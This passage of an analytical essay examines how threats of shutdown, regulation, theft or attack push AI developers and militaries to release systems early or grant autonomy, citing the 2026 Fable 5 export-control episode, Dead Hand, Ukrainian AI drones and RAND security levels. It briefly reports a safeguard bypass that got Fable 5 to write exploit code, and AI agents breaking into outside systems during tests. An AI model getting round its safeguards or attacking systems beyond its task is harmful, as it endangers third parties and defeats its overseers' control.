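Three days later, administration officials spent hours trying unsuccessfully to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the new model. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) gives an Anthropic source's account of what followed. The government phoned at 1 p.m. and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, citing a national security threat but giving no details. A letter from the Commerce Department arrived in the late afternoon, and by about 10 p.m. users had lost access to Fable 5.

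The letter barred foreign nationals, including those who lived in the United States or worked for Anthropic, from using either model. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* argues that officials knew this would happen and used export controls to block the model for Americans too. Officials had tried that morning to have the model withdrawn altogether, which supports this reading.

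Two reasons for the order emerged. Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards that led the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and write code showing how to exploit one of them. An official also said the model had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own national security systems, perhaps within a few weeks. Anthropic could address the first concern by improving its safeguards, but the second would require it to wait regardless of how good they were.

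In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), Anthropic objected that the weakness was narrow and that other public models could find the same flaws. It said that holding every company to this standard would essentially stop new releases across the industry. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments, but wanted a transparent process set out in law. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that the company later tested the Amazon examples on other models. Several less capable models found the same vulnerabilities, it reports, and every model tested could produce the demonstration, including Anthropic's own small Haiku 4.5. Anthropic had an interest in this result, but Amazon and the government had the same report and could have checked it.

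On 26 June a second letter allowed some trusted partners and Anthropic's own foreign employees to use Mythos 5 again. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time but also flagged more harmless requests. Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to its most capable models and more help with testing them.

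### Whether Anthropic launched early to avoid the review

Anthropic released Fable 5 a week after the executive order and about two months before the framework was due. A company that waited for the framework and then allowed the full 30 days would have launched around the end of August, twelve weeks after Fable 5. In *Reading between the lines of Trump’s new executive order on AI* (2026), Tess deBlanc-Knowles of the Atlantic Council had warned that under a voluntary scheme a developer might rush a model to market instead of waiting for the government. After the release, administration officials complained that Anthropic had failed to "honor" the order, according to Axios' *They screwed us* (2026).

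Although the timing is suspicious, the rest of the evidence suggests that Anthropic didn't rush the launch to avoid the review. The review was voluntary, so the company could have ignored it in September as easily as in June. In the month before launch, it moved staff from other teams to double the number of people working on Fable 5's safeguards. It says that American and British government testers were among those who spent thousands of hours attacking the safeguards in the weeks before the release. Most of this work must have predated the order, which came only seven days before the launch.

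Anthropic also had a commercial reason to move quickly, since OpenAI had matched Mythos Preview within about a month. Outsiders cannot tell without internal records whether the prospect of a review affected the launch date, but if Anthropic did launch early to avoid one, it gained three days of sales.

### What the courts can protect

The June letter was an "is-informed" letter, in which the Commerce Department privately tells a company that it needs a licence for particular exports. The department has often sent such letters to chip companies about customers in China. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) calls the breadth of this one unprecedented because it covered every foreign national in the world.

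Two of its legal claims were also new, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The department treated the model itself, and not only its weights or source code, as controlled technology. It also treated use of the model over the internet as an export. The department had said otherwise about cloud software in published opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014. Congress was also considering a bill to give the department that power, which suggests many legislators thought it lacked the power already. Mayer Brown still thinks the model's reported hacking abilities gave the government some factual basis for worrying about foreign military intelligence.

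The challenge came from a customer, Legion LegalTech, a San Jose company that makes software for lawyers and employs Canadian developers in Canada. It sued on 23 June, calling the harm "immediate, irreparable, and existential", as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown*. The government lifted the controls a week later.

Anthropic's separate case against the Pentagon shows how slow this protection can be. The government labelled the company a supply-chain risk in late February and early March, and a judge ruled the label illegal on 27 August. Six months is longer than most leads between American developers. A company deciding when to launch therefore can't count on a court to restore its model while the model is still ahead, even if the company is sure it will win.

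### OpenAI's launch two weeks later

OpenAI was preparing GPT-5.6 when Anthropic's models went offline. According to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026), the government asked OpenAI to release the model first to a small group of approved partners, the first time it had made such a request of an American AI company before a launch. A source said the reason was the model's "Mythos-like" capability.

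OpenAI agreed and began a limited preview on 26 June, the day of the second letter to Anthropic, by sending officials the names of customers and getting their views. In *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), it wrote that this kind of process should not become the "long-term default", because it kept the best tools from people who needed them, including those defending computer systems. But it called the step the strongest path to a wider release within weeks.

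Quartz (2026) reports that about 20 partners had access before the administration approved a general release on 9 July. OpenAI used the 13 days for more testing. It had planned two more weeks of attacks by human testers, according to *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026), and it sent technical staff to Washington to answer the government's questions.

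Axios's source said OpenAI had been working with officials on the release since before Anthropic's models went offline, which suggests that the shutdown of Fable 5 didn't prompt OpenAI to consult the government. The shutdown may still have made the government's request harder to refuse. OpenAI described its compliance as voluntary two weeks after Anthropic, its main competitor, had turned down a similar request and lost both models by that evening.

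### How exemptions for existing products create deadlines

New rules often exempt products already on the market, because recalling them would be expensive and their makers could not have known what the law would require. A company with a nearly finished product can then avoid a new rule, at least for a while, by launching before the rule takes effect.

The exemption doesn't need to be worth much to bring a launch forward. In the earlier timing model with no threat, the developer launches after 5.6 months and accepts an expected accident cost of 9. Suppose a rule takes effect just after month four, and complying with it costs a later entrant 5, a twentieth of the benefit from launching. The developer then does better to launch at month four, even though the expected accident cost rises to 20. Launching slightly before its best date loses the developer little, because the shorter delay offsets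 most of the added accident cost. If the rule took effect just after month two, the developer would launch in time to avoid it only if complying cost more than about 38. A deadline is therefore most likely to move a launch when it falls shortly before the planned date.

The European Union's AI Act contains an exemption of this kind. Its duties for general-purpose AI models began on 2 August 2025. Developers must document their models and publish a summary of the training data, and developers of the most capable models must also assess and reduce serious risks. A developer that put a model on the market before 2 August 2025 has until 2 August 2027 to comply.

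The two extra years are worth less than they seem. The European Commission could not fine developers under these rules until August 2026, so an early launch gave a developer only one extra year of protection from fines. Frontier models are also replaced quickly, and one from July 2025 would have few users left by 2027.

However, the Commission's July 2025 guidelines treat later versions built on the same main training run as the same model. A developer could therefore release an early version before the deadline and keep improving it afterwards. The first release might not have to be large, since the exemption depends on when the model reached the market, not how many people used it.

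Release dates show no sign of a rush. OpenAI published its gpt-oss models on 5 August 2025, three days after the cut-off, and released GPT-5 on 7 August. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.1 on 5 August. If either company had cared much about the exemption, it would probably have tried to launch a week earlier. Opus 4.1 is weaker evidence because it updated a model already on sale and may have qualified anyway. Both companies had also agreed to follow the EU's voluntary code of practice, which meant accepting much of the work of complying. Three launches can't rule out that a smaller developer hurried, but they suggest the exemption had little effect on the leading ones.

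Regulators can weaken the incentive by making the exemption depend on a date that has already passed when they announce it. They can also exempt only the version then on sale, so that every significant update has to comply. Both choices are harder on companies that planned in good faith, and the second could discourage developers from fixing a product's faults if a repair counted as an update.

### Landowners who cut their trees early

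The best measurements of people hurrying to avoid a rule come from logging in American forests. The red-cockaded woodpecker nests in old pines, and the Endangered Species Act restricts logging where the bird lives. Landowners can avoid the restriction by cutting their pines before the trees are old enough to attract it.

Lueck and Michael (2003), in *Preemptive Habitat Destruction under the Endangered Species Act*, tested whether owners did this in North Carolina. In records from more than 1,000 forest plots between 1984 and 1990, they found that the closer a plot was to known woodpecker colonies, the more likely its owner was to cut the timber, and the younger the trees were when cut. Zhang (2004) found a similar pattern in *Endangered Species and Timber Harvesting*, where an owner who knew of or suspected a group of woodpeckers within a mile was 25% more likely to cut.

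Plots near woodpeckers may differ from others in ways that also affect logging, such as soil, tree species or distance to a sawmill, and statistical controls can only partly correct for this. List, Margolis and Osgood (2006), in *Is the Endangered Species Act Endangering Species?*, isolated the effect of the threat better by comparing land before and after news about regulation. They studied development around Tucson, Arizona, where the government planned to protect the habitat of a small owl. Building sped up after events likely to alarm landowners, and their preferred estimate is that owners developed the land about a year sooner than they would have otherwise. Land inside the proposed habitat also lost value when the map came out, so owners had good reason to worry.

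These studies compare similar owners with and without the threat, so they come closer to testing for use-it-or-lose-it pressure than anything in the record of AI releases. But felling a tree ends the threat permanently, because woodpeckers can no longer nest in it. Launching a model ends the threat only if the law exempts existing models and the government respects the exemption. Already being on sale did not protect Fable 5 when the government acted.

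North Carolina also tried a remedy. From 1995, "safe harbor" agreements guaranteed landowners who looked after woodpecker habitat that more birds would not bring more restrictions. An equivalent for AI would assure developers that a model which passed an agreed review would stay on the market unless testers found something substantially new. Developers would then lose nothing by being careful, but the government would find it harder to respond to unforeseen dangers.

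### The green paradox and its critics

Climate economists have studied the same problem on a larger scale. Hans-Werner Sinn (2008) argued in *Public policies against global warming* that a plan to tighten climate policy gradually could increase emissions in the meantime, an effect economists call the green paradox. An oil producer that expects high taxes in twenty years earns more by selling its oil before then. If every producer does this, the price falls and people burn more oil.

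The evidence for the green paradox is mixed. Di Maria, Lange and van der Werf (2014), in *Should we be worried about the green paradox?*, studied American coal between 1990, when Congress passed limits on sulphur pollution, and 1995, when the limits took effect. Coal prices fell over that period, as the theory predicts. Power plants may have burned somewhat more coal, but they did not switch to coal with more sulphur, whose value the limits threatened most. The researchers concluded that the mechanism was probably real but that market conditions and other regulations prevented a green paradox.

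Lemoine (2017), in *Green Expectations*, studied the failure of a climate bill in the US Senate in April 2010. Coal futures rose when the bill collapsed, apparently because coal was worth storing again. Lemoine estimated that the prospect of the bill had added more than 12 million tons of carbon dioxide, a measurable but tiny effect equal to about 0.2% of the country's annual energy emissions.

Critics say the theory assumes that owners can sell fuel as fast as they like. *Hotelling under Pressure* (Anderson, Kellogg and Salant, 2018) found that output from existing Texas oil wells did not respond to prices, although drilling of new wells did. An owner who fears a future tax may therefore be unable to pump much faster from existing wells and unwilling to drill new ones. *Divestment prevails over the green paradox when anticipating strong future climate policies* (Bauer and colleagues, 2018)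 used computer models of the world's energy system to compare the effects of early fuel sales and reduced investment. In the models, investors stopped building coal plants about ten years before a strict policy began, and this reduced emissions by more than early sales increased them.

The response that Bauer and colleagues describe fits AI better than early oil sales do, because running a model does not use it up. An approaching ban, like insecure ownership of an oil field, may discourage investment in the next generation of AI while hastening use of the current one.

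### Pending bans and investigations

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026. The bill, which has not become law, would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, and would pause advanced AI development. The magazine *Reason* argued that it would criminalise AI that people already use. If so, launching early would not help a developer, because the ban would also apply to models already launched.

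Casar has since called a narrower ban a priority for the next Congress. It would prohibit recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI. This could create more pressure to hurry if companies think the ban is likely to pass, because they could have their models do as much research as possible before it takes effect and keep the results. Anthropic, at least, doesn't seem to be rushing, since it delayed training its next model while both proposals were pending.

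Investigations differ because they concern what a company has already done. The Federal Trade Commission confirmed in October that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible violations of consumer protection law. Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the European Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies as soon as that month, after they disclosed break-ins by their AI agents during tests. Since August the European Commission has been able to restrict a model's access to the European market.

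A company under investigation has little to gain from rushing a launch, which would give investigators another example of carelessness. It might hurry if it expected to lose access to Europe on a known date, but investigations seldom set such a date. The greater risk may be that companies will disclose less, because both of these inquiries followed incidents that the companies had made public.

The Pentagon's supply-chain label came out of the dispute over military use and had nothing to do with any release. Anthropic had refused contract terms allowing "all lawful purposes", as Fortune (2026) recounts. President Trump and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth responded by ordering every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products permanently and forbidding defence contractors to do any business with the company, even business unrelated to the military. The U.S. District Court for the Northern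 District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes these measures and calls the government's record justifying them "slim". Huamani (2026) reported for the Associated Press that the judge found the Pentagon had punished Anthropic for "arrogance".

Anthropic could not have avoided the label by launching a model earlier or later, but the label affects how developers interpret other threats. Just Security notes that it led some people to speculate that the June order was also aimed specifically at Anthropic. A company that believes the government's decisions depend on politics will expect less protection from an extra month of testing and may spend the month on something else. Clear rules reward caution more reliably, although they can also reward haste if they include a date and an exemption.

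### Consulting first and releasing later

A threat of shutdown can also delay a launch. The timing model gave this result for threats that continue after deployment, and the June order showed that the threat of shutdown is one of them. Before the order, a developer might have assumed that no government would switch off a product with millions of users. Anthropic lost Fable 5 for 19 days, after customers had begun to rely on it. OpenAI waited 13 days for a general release, and its model was not recalled. A developer comparing the two cases would probably choose to consult the government first.

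Meta had been even more cautious in July 2024, when it said it would keep an upcoming Llama model out of the European Union because the regulatory environment there was unpredictable. The forum essay *Concerning macrostrategic implications of Fable 5 export controls* argues that American developers may similarly slow down relative to Chinese ones because they do not know what the government will let them release, or even use internally. The essay considers this a bad reason to slow down. A developer guessing what officials want may spend the extra time on lobbying, although OpenAI used its delay for testing.

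*Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (Nolan, 2026) reports that most of the leading companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, met officials at the White House on 4 August and accepted a voluntary framework for consultation. The administration had still not published the framework by mid-October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) called it a de facto licensing system. The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, also objects that the government now decides when companies may release their models without any law authorizing it to do so.

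According to Nolan's sources, the framework applies to closed models and gives the government up to 30 days to review each one. It appears not to cover models with published weights. A developer that wanted to avoid the review could therefore publish its weights, which is the one kind of release that nobody can reverse. Few leading American companies are likely to give away their best model to save a month, but a company trying to catch up might.

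The framework may also affect how companies use their own models internally. The government reportedly wants to review models that are almost ready to launch, and would limit access by the developer's own employees during the review. A company would lose up to a month of research with its best model, so it has a reason to do as much of that research as possible before submitting the model.

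## Handing control to machines when operators or links may be cut off

An attack can kill the people who control a system, or cut their connection to it, and leave the system working. An owner who expects this has a reason to decide in advance what the system may do alone. Use-it-or-lose-it pressure then leads the owner to grant autonomy early, even to a system already in use. Armed forces have faced this problem since the 1950s, first with nuclear weapons and now with drones.

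### Permission to use nuclear weapons without asking

Pre-delegation means giving commanders permission in advance to use nuclear weapons without asking the president. The United States began with air defence. In February 1955 a panel led by James Killian, the president of MIT, concluded that there might be no time to get approval once radar had detected Soviet bombers. In April 1956 President Eisenhower allowed the military to fire nuclear anti-aircraft weapons in certain emergencies without further permission. These weapons made up as much as a fifth of the American arsenal in 1961, according to the National Security Archive's *Deployments Had Dangerous Potential Because of Predelegation Arrangements* (2010).

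Eisenhower also worried that an attack might leave commanders with nobody to authorize retaliation. *First Declassification of Eisenhower's Instructions to Commanders Predelegating Nuclear Weapons Use, 1959-1960* (Burr, 2001) describes how he let a few top commanders retaliate with nuclear weapons if an enemy attacked American territory or major American forces and the commanders could not reach the president. Their authority lasted only until they could contact him or his successor.

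For forces overseas, the instructions mostly did not distinguish nuclear attacks from conventional ones, which was a dangerous gap. If Soviet-bloc troops had overrun American forces in West Germany, the American commander in Europe could have started a nuclear war on his own authority. Eisenhower repeatedly tightened the wording so that nobody would assume this authority "through accident or misinformation". He also wanted only six or seven commanders to read the instructions.

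Civilian leaders can lose track of what they have delegated. During the 1962 Cuban missile crisis, senior defence officials wanted to meet any bomber attack with conventional weapons. The National Security Archive reports that they did not realise how far the air defence plans relied on nuclear weapons alone.

### The Soviet Dead Hand

Soviet leaders feared that a surprise attack would kill them before they could order retaliation. Their engineers designed a system called Perimeter, better known as Dead Hand, to send the order anyway. Blair (1993), in *Russia's Doomsday Weapons*, drew on interviews with people who had built and run it, and described these steps:

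1. In a crisis, the general staff sends a radio station near Moscow part of the code that unlocks the missiles.
2. Instruments at the station check for nuclear explosions nearby and for a break in communications with the general staff.
3. If they detect both, the equipment composes a launch order and transmits it to special rockets up to 600 miles away.
4. These rockets take off and broadcast the order for about half an hour as they fly over the missile fields. The missiles below then launch without any help from their crews.

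Sources disagree about how much of this was automatic. Blair wrote that a small team carried out some mechanical procedures and everything else was automatic. According to *The Structure and Operations of Strategic Nuclear Forces*, the designers planned a mode in which the rockets would launch unless someone sent a stop order in time. The Soviet Union apparently never deployed it, because the stop order might not work. In this account, a person still has to order the launch.

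That person might have little information to act on. *False Alarms, True Dangers?*, a RAND paper by Barrett, describes an official in a bunker who would know only that the instruments had registered an explosion and that the lines to headquarters were dead. Barrett lists events that could look like an American attack, including a terrorist's nuclear bomb, a strike by another country, and a meteorite explosion that coincided with a communications failure.

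Requiring two signals gives good protection only if they are unlikely to be false at the same time. Suppose each false signal occurs on one day in a thousand. If the two were independent, both would occur on the same day only once in a million days. But a terrorist's bomb near Moscow could set off the instruments and cut the lines at the same moment, and in that case the second signal would add almost no protection.

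Dead Hand may nevertheless have made leaders less likely to fire too early. Leaders who trust that retaliation will follow even if they die have less need to launch on warning, so they can wait to see whether an alarm is false. Barrett suggests that Soviet generals were the most important audience for the system, which would explain why the government kept it secret from the Americans it was supposed to deter. The system preserved the ability to order retaliation after an attack, roughly as submarines preserve the missiles. Granting autonomy in advance can therefore reduce the pressure to use a weapon early, but it also creates a new way for a mistake to start a war.

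Rendall and colleagues think AI could make such systems attractive again, especially to weaker nuclear states that are losing ground. Several governments have recently promised not to delegate launch decisions to AI, but Rendall and colleagues doubt that every nuclear power would keep to this.

### From jammed radios to drones that steer themselves

The clearest current case is the war in Ukraine. Both armies use first-person-view drones, small aircraft that a pilot wearing video goggles flies into a target. The pilot depends on a radio link, which the enemy can attack. CSIS's *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a think-tank study from March 2025, explains how software came to take over the end of the flight:

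1. **Jamming.** Soldiers broadcast powerful radio noise on the frequencies that drones use. A portable jammer protects an area of about 200 to 300 metres around a valuable target.
2. **Loss of control.** The pilot's commands no longer reach the drone, which usually happens just as it needs the most precise steering.
3. **Target recognition.** A small onboard computer picks out vehicles, guns or people in the camera's picture. In combat it can do this from about a kilometre away, well outside the range of a portable jammer.
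4. **Lock-on.** The pilot confirms the target while the link still works and tells the drone to attack it.
5. **Terminal guidance.** The drone flies the last stretch by itself, following the target in its camera and correcting for wind and movement.

Longer-range drones also have to navigate without satellite signals, which jammers can block or falsify. According to Euromaidan Press' *How Ukraine is integrating AI into its long range drone strike system* (2026), these drones compare the roads and rivers below them with stored satellite images.

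In the five steps above, a person still chooses the target but may lose the chance to call off the attack. If a truck turns out to be carrying civilians, nobody can stop a drone that has locked on to it and lost its link. A jammed drone without this software cannot be recalled either, but it will probably miss.

### Hit rates and numbers

*I Fought in Ukraine and Here's Why FPV Drones Kind of Suck* (Jajcay, 2025) reports statistics from Jajcay's six months with a Ukrainian drone team in 2024 and 2025. The team hit its target on 43% of its flights, lost 31% to enemy jamming and lost another 3% to its own side's jammers. The success rate falls to between 20 and 30% if missions the team refused to fly, for example because of bad weather or known jamming, also count as failures.

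Other figures vary widely. In 2024 a Ukrainian official said that the hit rate of manually flown drones had fallen to 30–50%, according to GZERO Media's *Ukraine deploys AI-powered drones against Russia*.

| Source | Drones | Hit rate |
|---|---|---|
| Ukrainian official, 2024 | Flown by hand | 30–50% |
| Jajcay, 2024–25 | Flown by hand, one team | 43% |
| CSIS, March 2025 | Flown by hand | 10–20% |
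| CSIS, March 2025 | Self-steering at the end | 70–80% |

The benefit of self-steering depends on the hit rate without it. A hit rate of 75% is five times 15% but less than double 43%. CSIS relied on interviews with officials and manufacturers, who had reasons to praise the technology, and it notes that the drones often miss the most vulnerable part of a vehicle. Jajcay's records suggest that 75% is at least possible. If every drone his team lost to enemy jamming had hit its target, the team's hit rate would have been 74%.

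Ukraine began buying AI-guided drones in quantity in 2024, when it ordered 10,000 of them out of nearly 2 million in all, or about 0.5%. Breaking Defense (2025) reported an estimate that the military wanted to raise this share to at least half in 2025, which would have meant about a million. It is unclear whether Ukraine reached that share. *Ukrainian Drones Use AI to Hit Targets Despite Jamming* (Pavlov and Hunder, November 2025) reported that Ukraine had dozens of such systems and had installed some of them in thousands of drones, but gave no total.

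The technology spread quickly in 2026. *Suddenly, Ukraine's A.I. Drones Are Everywhere* (Axe, 2026) describes its move from short-range drones to fixed-wing models that attack supply convoys up to about 150 miles behind the front. One of these is the Hornet, which can fly more than 200 km. *Ukraine uses more than 10,000 Hornet loitering munitions in Russia strikes* (Rozouvan, 2026) cites a defence source who said Ukraine had fired more than 10,000 Hornets in three months, mostly using AI guidance and targeting. That is as many as all the AI-guided drones in Ukraine's 2024 order.

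Jamming was a major reason for the change. Ukrainian developers turned to AI in 2023 to defeat it, according to Trench Art's *More Of Ukraine's A.I. Drones Roam Deeper Into The Russian Logistical Zone* (2026). But hills and buildings also block radio signals, Ukraine has too few soldiers, and a delay of two or three seconds makes a fast vehicle hard to hit under manual control. CSIS adds that soldiers can learn to use the self-steering modes in a day or less. Ukraine would therefore probably have adopted some autonomy without jamming, but later. Ukraine's experience is still much stronger evidence that a threat hastens autonomy than anything in the record of AI companies, because the software takes over when the enemy cuts the link.

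Ukraine says that a human must make every decision to strike. *Jamming tvinger frem KI-droner i Ukraina* (Valle, June 2026) reported that people still flew the drones until the final approach, and that full autonomy might be technically possible but was hardly desirable for the military. The Hornet makes Ukraine's rule harder to interpret. Rozouvan writes that it can detect, track and attack targets autonomously, and Trench Art describes Hornets searching for supply trucks as far as 100 miles from the front. If a Hornet finds a truck on its own, the human may have decided only where it should look. Russia uses AI-guided drones too, and NPR's *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* (2026) reports President Zelenskyy's warning that AI could lead decisions on the battlefield as soon as next year.

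### Keeping a person connected

An army can also protect the link against jamming. Some drones trail a thin fibre-optic cable that carries the pilot's commands and the camera's picture. Because they use no radio signal, jamming has no effect on them, and the pilot stays in control until impact. But the cable can snag, and the drone cannot easily circle or turn back. Jajcay wrote in 2025 that a drone with 10 km of cable cost about twice as much as a radio-controlled one, and that several pilots he knew resisted using them.

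Fibre-optic drones can still be very effective. The Atlantic Council credits Russia's with helping to make Ukraine's position in the Kursk region unsustainable before its withdrawal in March 2025. Ukraine lost 25% more vehicles there than Russia did. Russia has also kept its pilots connected by satellite, and began fitting drones with Starlink terminals in large numbers around January 2026, according to the Institute for the Study of War's *Russia's Quest to Intensify The Theater-Wide Battlefield Air Interdiction Campaign*.

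The same threat therefore produced different responses. Ukraine relies much less on cable than Russia does, and cable has become expensive. According to the Kyiv Independent, a 50 km spool now costs about $2,500, up from about $300, while a radio-controlled drone can cost as little as $350. How much autonomy an army gives its weapons depends partly on the price of keeping a person in control, so a government that wanted to slow the move to autonomous weapons could make secure links cheaper, as well as trying to restrict the software.

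### Automated cyber defence

Defending a computer network poses the same problem as shooting down bombers did in 1956, because an attack may be over before anyone can approve a response. Suppose an intruder starts with one computer and doubles the number under its control every minute. A program that disconnects infected computers after one minute has two to deal with, but if it waits ten minutes for a person's approval, it has 1,024. An owner who expects such an attack has to give permission beforehand or accept that approval will come too late.

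This permission is much safer to give if the owner can easily undo what the program does. If the program disconnects an office computer by mistake, someone loses an hour's work, and an engineer can reconnect the computer. The same mistake in a hospital could hurt a patient. Striking back at the attacker is riskier still, since the attack may come through a computer that belongs to someone else. The case for automation is therefore strong for isolating machines and much weaker for retaliation.

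An AI agent may also need wider powers than a program that follows fixed rules. To stop an unfamiliar attack, it might have to change passwords, rewrite security settings or shut down services. Rendall and colleagues point out that clever adversaries can manipulate frontier AI systems, and that AI is useful for undermining cyber defences as well as improving them. An attacker who fooled the defending agent might get it to shut down the services it was protecting.

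Automatic retaliation against military networks could be especially dangerous. Barrett warns that Dead Hand's operators might mistake a cyberattack on their communications for part of a nuclear strike. A defensive program that cut those communications would produce one of the two signals the system checks for, even though nobody had decided to threaten Russia.

### Research agents inside AI companies

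The threats to AI companies seldom cut people off from a system that keeps running. A theft leaves the company's staff and their connections in place, and bombing a data centre stops the AI agents running there. A broken connection to a distant data centre that was still working would be a closer match, but the company could set its agents to pause when they lost contact. Wohlstetter's bombers followed the same rule, turning back unless they received a further order. Pausing would only delay a research agent's work, whereas a drone that stopped in mid-flight would fail.

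A government order could also cut people off from a model. The June 2026 order against Anthropic covered the company's foreign employees, so it could have left fewer people to supervise its models. But Anthropic switched the models off, so it had no reason to let them work unsupervised.

Theft and sabotage could still lead a company to give its agents more freedom if it expected to lose its lead or its computers soon, because waiting for people to approve each experiment would use up time it did not have. The known responses to actual thefts and copying do not show this happening. Developers hid their models' reasoning, closed accounts and shared warnings, none of which gives an agent more freedom in research. OpenAI increased its monitoring after its own agents attacked outside systems, and Anthropic plans to wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research.

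These responses are weak evidence about what happens inside the companies, because a developer can drop an approval step without telling anyone. Even if the change became known, the developer might have made it for commercial reasons. The best evidence would therefore be an internal rule, adopted in response to a security warning, that let agents start experiments without approval.

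## Whether stronger security reduces the pressure to rush

Nuclear strategists' main remedy for use-it-or-lose-it pressure was a force that could survive an attack, so that its owner could wait. The equivalent for an AI developer would be weights that spies cannot copy and computers that keep working after an attack. Better security should therefore make a developer more patient. But it takes time and money, and it may alarm rivals. A developer that knows its security is weak may also decide to wait until its security improves, as Anthropic did in November 2026.

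### RAND's five security levels

*Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 RAND report by Nevo, Karpur and colleagues, defines the security levels SL1 to SL5. A developer has reached a level if its protection would probably defeat the attackers described for that level.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Largest attack of this kind |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, $1,000 |
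| SL2 | Professional hackers looking for an easy target | One person, several weeks, $10,000 |
| SL3 | Criminal gangs and insiders | Ten people, several months, $1 million |
| SL4 | Routine operations by the leading state hacking agencies | A hundred people, a year, $10 million |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the best of those agencies | A thousand people, several years, $1 billion |

The two lowest levels mostly require good office practice, such as installing updates promptly and keeping weights on servers instead of laptops. But the speaker in *Security*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, says that researchers' own machines sometimes still hold weights. For SL3, a developer also has to keep fewer copies of the weights, give fewer people access to them, and watch for employees who might steal them.

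The highest security levels require isolated networks, special hardware that lets people use a model without reading its weights, and physical limits on how fast data can leave the building. Suppose the weights fill one terabyte and the only outgoing connection carries 100 kilobytes a second. A thief who controlled every computer inside would need about 116 days to send the file out, but a small research team could easily get text answers through the same connection. A service with millions of customers needs a much faster connection, so an unreleased model is easier to protect than a popular one. This gives a developer that fears theft a reason to keep its first deployments small.

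*SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a first attempt to turn the top security level into requirements for data centres, assumes attackers whose expertise is years ahead of anything public. Few companies could stop such attackers alone. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) cites RAND's finding that it may be impossible to keep model weights from a determined state without government help. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo proposes a national programme to provide that help.

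Perfect security for model weights would not fully protect a developer's lead, because a rival can also learn the methods used to build the model. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) identifies 44 ways for an attacker to obtain these methods and sets out five separate security levels for them. Methods are harder to secure than weights because they are scattered through source code, documents and people's memories, and an employee can reveal some of them in a short conversation.

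### Where leading developers stand in 2026

Developers say little publicly about their security levels, so most assessments are outsiders' estimates. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, which appeared after the unauthorised access to Mythos Preview in April 2026, puts frontier companies at roughly SL3, a level that would stop criminal gangs but not a capable state.

An older post, *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing*, was more critical. It reported that Google DeepMind said it had implemented SL2, and guessed that OpenAI was slightly above SL2. It also criticised Anthropic for excluding some insiders from its security standard just before it had to meet the standard. The exclusion matters because many outside attackers can get in by hacking an insider. Google DeepMind's own framework recommends protection close to SL4 for models that have largely replaced people in AI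 research, two levels above what the company said it had.

The two estimates may differ because security improved between them, or because both are guesses. Neither estimate puts any company at SL4. In November 2026, Anthropic's Amodei wrote that the next generation of models would need better security than the company then had.

### How security buys time

In the timing model, a lower hazard rate lets the developer test for longer if deployment would end the threat or if the system yields most of its value quickly. Deploying an AI system seldom ends the threat, so better security allows the most extra testing time for models that a company uses for its own research.

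Security also protects the lead that Anthropic's promise to delay depends on. But leads usually last only a few months, so even perfect security would leave most of the pressure from competitors in place.

Protection against sabotage works differently, because a project can survive some attacks without preventing them. If a company spreads its computers equally over four sites and an attack destroys one site, the company loses a quarter of its capacity instead of all of it. The effective hazard falls by three-quarters, even if attacks are just as frequent.

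### AGI Rideout, a survivable force for AI

Frelinger and Mueller make the most direct attempt to apply this Cold War remedy to AI. To strategists, "riding out" an attack means absorbing it before responding, instead of launching on warning. Under their AGI Rideout strategy, published by RAND in April 2026, the United States would prepare to ride out the arrival of AGI in much the same way. They worry about an all-out race in which governments expect that the first country to reach AGI will gain an overwhelming and lasting advantage.

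Frelinger and Mueller's strategy has two main parts. The United States would make its AI companies and their infrastructure more resilient, so that an attack on them would achieve less, and would develop ways to counter an adversary's AI-enabled weapons, which could change quickly. Resilience reduces use-it-or-lose-it pressure, while countermeasures reduce ordinary race pressure by making it less disastrous to come second. Their goal is for the country to avoid a strategic disaster whatever course the race takes, and to keep as many options open as possible, rather than to win the race or slow it down.

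According to an anonymous online critique, *ANALYTICAL EVALUATION REPORT* (2026), the paper proposes a Strategic AI Response Agency and a National Intelligence Center for AI, which would monitor foreign projects. The critique says the paper also calls the strategy relatively cheap, which the critic doubts because spare capacity, dispersal and new agencies all cost money.

Mueller had already described possible forms of resilience in his essay for the RAND collection by Kreps and colleagues. Developers could conceal important sites, defend them actively, harden them, and build spare capacity, including in allied countries. Hardening a data centre against missiles has little in common with securing software against hackers or preventing employees from being bribed. Mueller considers most of these measures attractive because they add little to a country's ability to attack others. He also thinks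 the size and variety of the American AI industry already make it hard to cripple.

Mazarr similarly proposes that the United States and China formally promise not to attack each other's AI progress, and that they disperse, hide and defend their infrastructure so that neither has to rely on the promise. He compares this to the secure retaliatory forces that kept the nuclear peace, and argues that MAIM, in which rivals answer a bid for AI dominance with sabotage, reverses the logic of that peace.

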